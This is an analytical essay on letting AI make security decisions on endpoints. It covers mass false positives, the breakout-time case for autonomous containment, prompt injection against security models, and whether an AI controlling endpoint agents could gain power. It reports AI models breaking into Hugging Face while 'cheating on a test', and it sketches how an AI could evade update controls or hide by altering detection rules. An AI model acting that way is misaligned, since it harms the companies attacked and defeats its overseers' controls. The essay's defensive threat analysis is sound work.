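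AI that writes rules is easier to test than AI that makes live decisions. NVIDIA's Justin Boitano said in an interview that SafeMind's defending model writes rules that would have detected or stopped the attacking model (Villamil, 2026, *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models*). These rules are fixed, so people can read and test them before release. The vendor would still need to test every rule, because a bad one could reach far more machines than a bad containment decision.

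### Wrong verdicts that spread without AI

Security software sometimes treats a harmless file as malicious, an error called a false positive. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) explains that these errors are hard to avoid because a product has to catch real attacks without disrupting people's work, while attackers try hard to make malicious files look legitimate. When millions of machines use the same rule, they can all misclassify the same harmless file within hours.

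In April 2010, a McAfee update wrongly flagged an essential part of Windows as a virus. The company posted the update at 9 a.m. Eastern time, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reported that customers' central management software then helped the update spread faster through their networks. The same software could not deliver the correction because the damaged machines had lost their network connections.

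At one multinational company, 50,000 PCs restarted repeatedly, and a technician had to repair each one by hand, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* quoted an estimate of 30 minutes' work per PC, which would be 25,000 hours for the multinational alone.

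McAfee said the update had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers. This doesn't show what share of machines was affected, since the multinational with 50,000 broken PCs counts as one customer. Half of one percent of McAfee's business users, who numbered about 60 million, would be 300,000, which matches the highest guess IEEE Spectrum mentioned for the number of machines, but this calculation treats a share of customers as a share of users.

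McAfee initially said that the update "passed our quality testing", according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. It later said that a recent change to its test environment had let the faulty file out. Customers who had left a certain scanning option off, its default setting, avoided the problem. One of Bruneau's readers worked at a company that had another safeguard, which was to try each update on a group of evaluation machines before sending it to the rest.

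Microsoft made a less damaging mistake on 13 January 2023, when Defender began deleting shortcuts, the icons people click to open programs. The cause was a rule meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from using certain Windows functions. After an update to Defender's detection content, the rule also matched harmless shortcut files. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) states that the fault affected only customers who had set the rule to block and had installed one of the faulty updates.

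Microsoft's correction stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts. Ten days later, the company was on version 5.0 of a script for restoring them, and its recovery steps covered many but not all of the affected programs. Releasing a wrongly isolated machine is much easier than restoring deleted shortcuts, which is a good reason to let AI isolate machines before letting it delete files.

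A user-mode product with permission to delete files could have made both mistakes, so moving security software out of the kernel would not have prevented either one.

Defender made another such mistake in 2026. After an update on 30 April, it flagged legitimate root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs are genuine. On some machines Defender also removed the certificates, according to Underhill's *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware*.

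### The same mistake with a model

Machine-learning models can also make the same mistake for many customers at once. In April 2025, a model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses, marked legitimate Adobe emails as spam for about 50 hours. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* attributed the error to the emails' similarity to real spam. The next day, users noticed that the service was quarantining Gmail messages. Microsoft fixed that by going back to an earlier version of the model, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online*.

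These mistakes only misplaced emails, but a containment model that was wrong for 50 hours could shut down a company. The Gmail fix is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the fault came with a new version of the model, and staged release can catch such faults. It cannot catch a mistake that a model makes when it processes something new after months on every machine.

An example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a model makes one judgement a day on each of 10 million machines and orders a wrong containment once in 10 million judgements. If the errors are independent, the expected number per day is:

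10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1

The worst day in a typical year would bring about five wrong containments. Now suppose a popular program releases a new version, 5% of the machines install it on the same day, and the model mistakes it for an attack:

10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000

The model disconnected half a million machines in one day. Until then it had been wrong only about once a day, so there was no sign of this in its record.

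Ten million judgements a day is a realistic scale. CrowdStrike's threat hunters identify more than 14 million possible signs of attack a day, which lead to just over 36,000 customer alerts a year, or about 99 a day, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. If the model in the example correctly contained 99 machines a day and wrongly contained one, 99% of its containments would be correct, the level Microsoft reports for its own system. If it made 500,000 mistakes on one day, fewer than 7% of that year's containments would be correct.

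Rob Allen of ThreatLocker, a competing security vendor, argues in *AI Can ‘Self-Create Attacks’ But Security Controls Aren’t Keeping Up* (Alspach, 2026) that AI-powered security tools are often not accurate enough to avoid "catastrophic" outcomes. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the example supports part of his argument. Higher accuracy under ordinary conditions would not prevent a widespread failure, because that depends on how many machines encounter the same confusing event.

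A limit on containments would help more. Suppose the 10 million machines belong to 10,000 customers with 1,000 machines each, and the new program is on 50 machines at each customer. If every customer allowed at most 10 automatic containments a day, the total would fall from 500,000 to 100,000. If the vendor paused the whole system after 1,000 containments, the total would be about 1,000.

The vendor is also better placed to recognise the mistake, because it can see that thousands of customers have the same problem with the same program. A customer who sees 50 contained machines could easily believe it is under attack, and text/plain advises extreme care before deciding that a detection is false. That advice is sensible for one file but would slow the response to a mass error. However, a real attack spreading quickly would also trigger a vendor-wide pause, and someone would have to decide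 within minutes whether the cause was an attack or an error.

AI agents on customers' machines could plausibly cause such mistakes. They already trigger far more of CrowdStrike's detection leads than people do, and CrowdStrike (2026) says this makes it harder to tell malicious activity from normal AI behaviour. An update to a popular coding assistant could change its behaviour on hundreds of thousands of machines overnight.

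Using two vendors might offer less protection than it does now if both built their models on the same base. SafeMind uses NVIDIA's open Nemotron models, which other security companies could adopt too. Different training data would probably make the vendors' models disagree in many cases, but it's unclear how often they would make the same mistake.

### How much time there is for approval

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, made the case for acting without approval at the company's conference in September 2026. The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time it takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. Kurtz said CrowdStrike's figure had fallen from 62 minutes to 48 and then to 29, but was now obsolete because attacks happen at "inference speed", the speed at which an AI model produces its output. He said there was "actually no time at all to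 deal with these attacks" (Alspach, 2026, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*).

CrowdStrike's measurements support a weaker claim. The 29 minutes is an average for criminal intrusions in 2025, and in one case data theft began within four minutes (CrowdStrike, 2026). An analyst on duty can probably review an alert within 29 minutes but not within four, and a company with no night staff may not manage even 29.

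Discussions of attack speed often focus on the fastest cases. Veiga (2026), in *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity*, quotes the analyst Dave Vellante as saying that breakout time had fallen from two minutes to about 30 seconds. Those figures are far below the averages Kurtz listed, so they must be the fastest recorded times.

Google's incident response company, Mandiant, found an even larger change, but AI did not cause it. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in (Kutscher, 2026). Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

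Mandiant also found that the median time intruders spent in a network before anyone detected them rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days in espionage cases. If a company takes 14 days to notice an attack, removing a ten-minute approval step shortens the attack by about 0.05%. Mandiant investigates intrusions that succeeded, so its figures exclude attacks that automatic defences stopped immediately. But they show that slow detection is often a much bigger problem than slow approval.

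These figures describe 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. In July 2026, AI agents carried out an entire intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They took many thousands of actions and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This confirms Kurtz's point that AI can run an attack without a person directing each step.

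The Hugging Face intrusion is weaker evidence that there was no time for approval. The company's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, but Kurtz himself said that the system did not raise enough alarms to page administrators. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. If someone had received such an alert early on, they would have had hours to approve a response.

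A company can also gain speed from AI without giving it authority over machines, such as the power to isolate them. Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually take days. They had to use an open model on their own servers because commercial models refused to process the attack data.

CrowdStrike's August 2026 threat report includes automated attacks, while earlier editions counted only attacks with a person at the keyboard, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Some of any apparent increase in attacks over earlier years could therefore come from the change in counting method.

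Overall, the evidence supports letting AI take quick steps that are easy to reverse, but not removing approval everywhere. A company could let a model isolate a laptop for 30 minutes and reconnect it automatically unless an analyst extends the isolation. An attacker might wait for the laptop to reconnect, but the analyst would have had half an hour to investigate. Where the company requires approval, someone must always be available to give it.

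### Attackers can write some of what the model reads

A language model that investigates an alert may read file names, commands, scripts and emails, some of which the attacker may have written. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts text in this material that the model then treats as an instruction.

CrowdStrike reported that attackers had already injected malicious prompts into ordinary AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Microsoft (2026) also warns that attackers can use AI to execute malicious commands. Mandiant's testers now include prompt injection when they check customers' defences, according to Kutscher.

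An attacker could manipulate a security model to make a real attack look harmless, so that nobody investigates, or to make healthy machines look compromised, so that the company's own defences disconnect them. The second tactic might let an attacker who controlled one laptop disrupt a server without breaking into it.

The evidence for attacks on general AI tools, such as those in CrowdStrike's 90 cases, is much stronger than the evidence for attacks on systems that order containment. Still, security models have to process material from attackers to work, so vendors can't prevent these attacks by withholding it.

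Attackers have always tried to deceive security software, and they often get past fixed rules by changing their malware slightly. A rule that fails this way misjudges a file, but a language model with access to response functions might also follow the attacker's instructions and use those functions on other machines.

A customer can reduce this risk by allowing the model that reads suspicious material to return only a verdict, such as "malicious" or "harmless". Ordinary software then decides what to do, using rules that the model cannot change. An attacker who manipulates the model could still cause a wrong verdict, but could not use the model to choose a new target or run a command.

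### Whether it would give an AI system a strong starting position

Endpoint agents run on millions of machines, resist removal and accept remote instructions, so a capable AI system that gained control of them would not have to break into each machine separately. Some argue that this would give the system a strong starting position for gaining power or doing damage, whether it was misaligned (acting against its developer's intentions) or serving someone who had stolen it.

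For this to happen, an AI system would have to be able and willing to break into computers without permission. The Hugging Face intrusion is strong evidence that this is possible. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time and had not meant them to attack another company.

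The models' goal was narrow, however. In an interview reported by Villamil, Kurtz said that they "were just cheating on a test". Their actions show that an AI system can break into a company while pursuing another goal, but they are not an example of one trying to gain lasting control over machines.

The system would also have to gain control of the security software. How much it could then do would depend on the kind of control it had.

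| What the AI system controls | What it could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Response functions at one customer | Isolate machines there, and run commands if its permissions allow | The customer's policy, human approval and limits on the number of actions |
| Response functions at many customers | Do the same at all of them | Each customer's separate permissions, unless one vendor service holds them all |
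| The vendor's updates | Change detection rules or program code on most of the installed base | Signing, staged release, human approval and customers' control over timing |

AI systems can already have the first kind of control, since CrowdStrike sells workflows in which AI can order containment without approval. Control at many customers is also partly in place. Microsoft's attack disruption orders containment for many companies from the cloud, although its models can take only a fixed set of actions and cannot run arbitrary commands. No vendor has said that an AI agent can release updates to all its customers by itself.

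An AI system might take that authority without being given it. People have hijacked other software supply chains. In 2026 North Korean hackers used stolen credentials to put malware into a widely used JavaScript package, and another group compromised more than 300 software components in one day, according to CrowdStrike. Many software components each depend on a few volunteers, so a large security vendor should be harder to compromise. The AI agents at Hugging Face also stole credentials, but the company checked its published software and found that they had not tampered with it.

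Someone who stole a copy of SafeMind and ran it on their own computers would have a skilled assistant, but not its permissions or any connection to CrowdStrike's customers. They would still need to break into the vendor or its customers. Taking over a model where it already runs would be more dangerous, because the attacker would gain whatever permissions the vendor or customer had given it.

The controls on updates work only to the extent that they are separate from each other. Signing shows that a file came from someone with the vendor's signing key, but not that the file is safe. Staged release works badly against deliberate sabotage. A person who approves a dozen updates a day may stop reading them closely.

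An AI system that writes updates should not also be able to sign, approve or release them, because one compromise could then defeat several controls at once. Suppose, for illustration, that signing, staging, human approval and customers' timing controls would each fail to stop a malicious update one time in ten. If they failed independently, a malicious update would get past all four once in 10,000 attempts. If an intruder who took over the release system could both sign files and skip the stages, those two controls would count as one, and the update would get through once in 1,000 attempts. If the same intruder could also approve the update, it would get through once in 100.

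Control of the software could also help an AI system avoid detection. According to Villamil, Kurtz wants Falcon to find and monitor the AI agents running on customers' machines. If many companies come to rely on Falcon for this, an AI system that controlled it could hide its own activity by changing only a few rules, without causing a crash.

### Reasons to doubt that the advantage would be large

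CrowdStrike's engineers can already change the rules on millions of machines, and its customers accept that risk. Giving an AI system the same access would not create a new power, and the vendor can restrict and record the system's actions as it does an employee's.

Replacing people with AI removes some protection against misuse. A malicious employee usually has to hide the plan from colleagues, works at human speed, and risks prison. Copies of one AI model could act on thousands of customers' systems at once, and all of them would share any flaw in the model. A vendor would therefore need stricter limits on an AI system than on an engineer with the same job.

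Disabling machines is much easier than directing them, and the July 2024 failure is evidence only that a vendor's update can disable them. An AI system that crashed or isolated machines would also be unable to use them.

Disabling machines could still help an AI system stop people from responding to something else. The advantage would probably be brief, since most of the machines that crashed in July 2024 were working again within days. Recovery could take longer if someone actively interfered with it, but staff could still repair machines by hand.

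An AI system could direct machines only through remote commands, which customers can restrict, or a program update. A malicious update would be more powerful than remote commands, but the vendor's staged release would give people more time to notice it.

A customer that distrusted its vendor could also block the vendor's cloud service at its firewall, or unplug its most important servers from the network. This would be expensive, especially for a hospital, and software already on the machines would keep following its last instructions, but no new instructions could arrive through that connection.

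All of this depends on people noticing that something is wrong. People would notice a mass shutdown within minutes, and companies would start disconnecting machines. An AI system that used the software only to exempt one program from detection could keep its advantage for months. The most useful defence against this is a separate record of every rule and policy change, kept where neither the endpoint agent nor the AI system can alter it.
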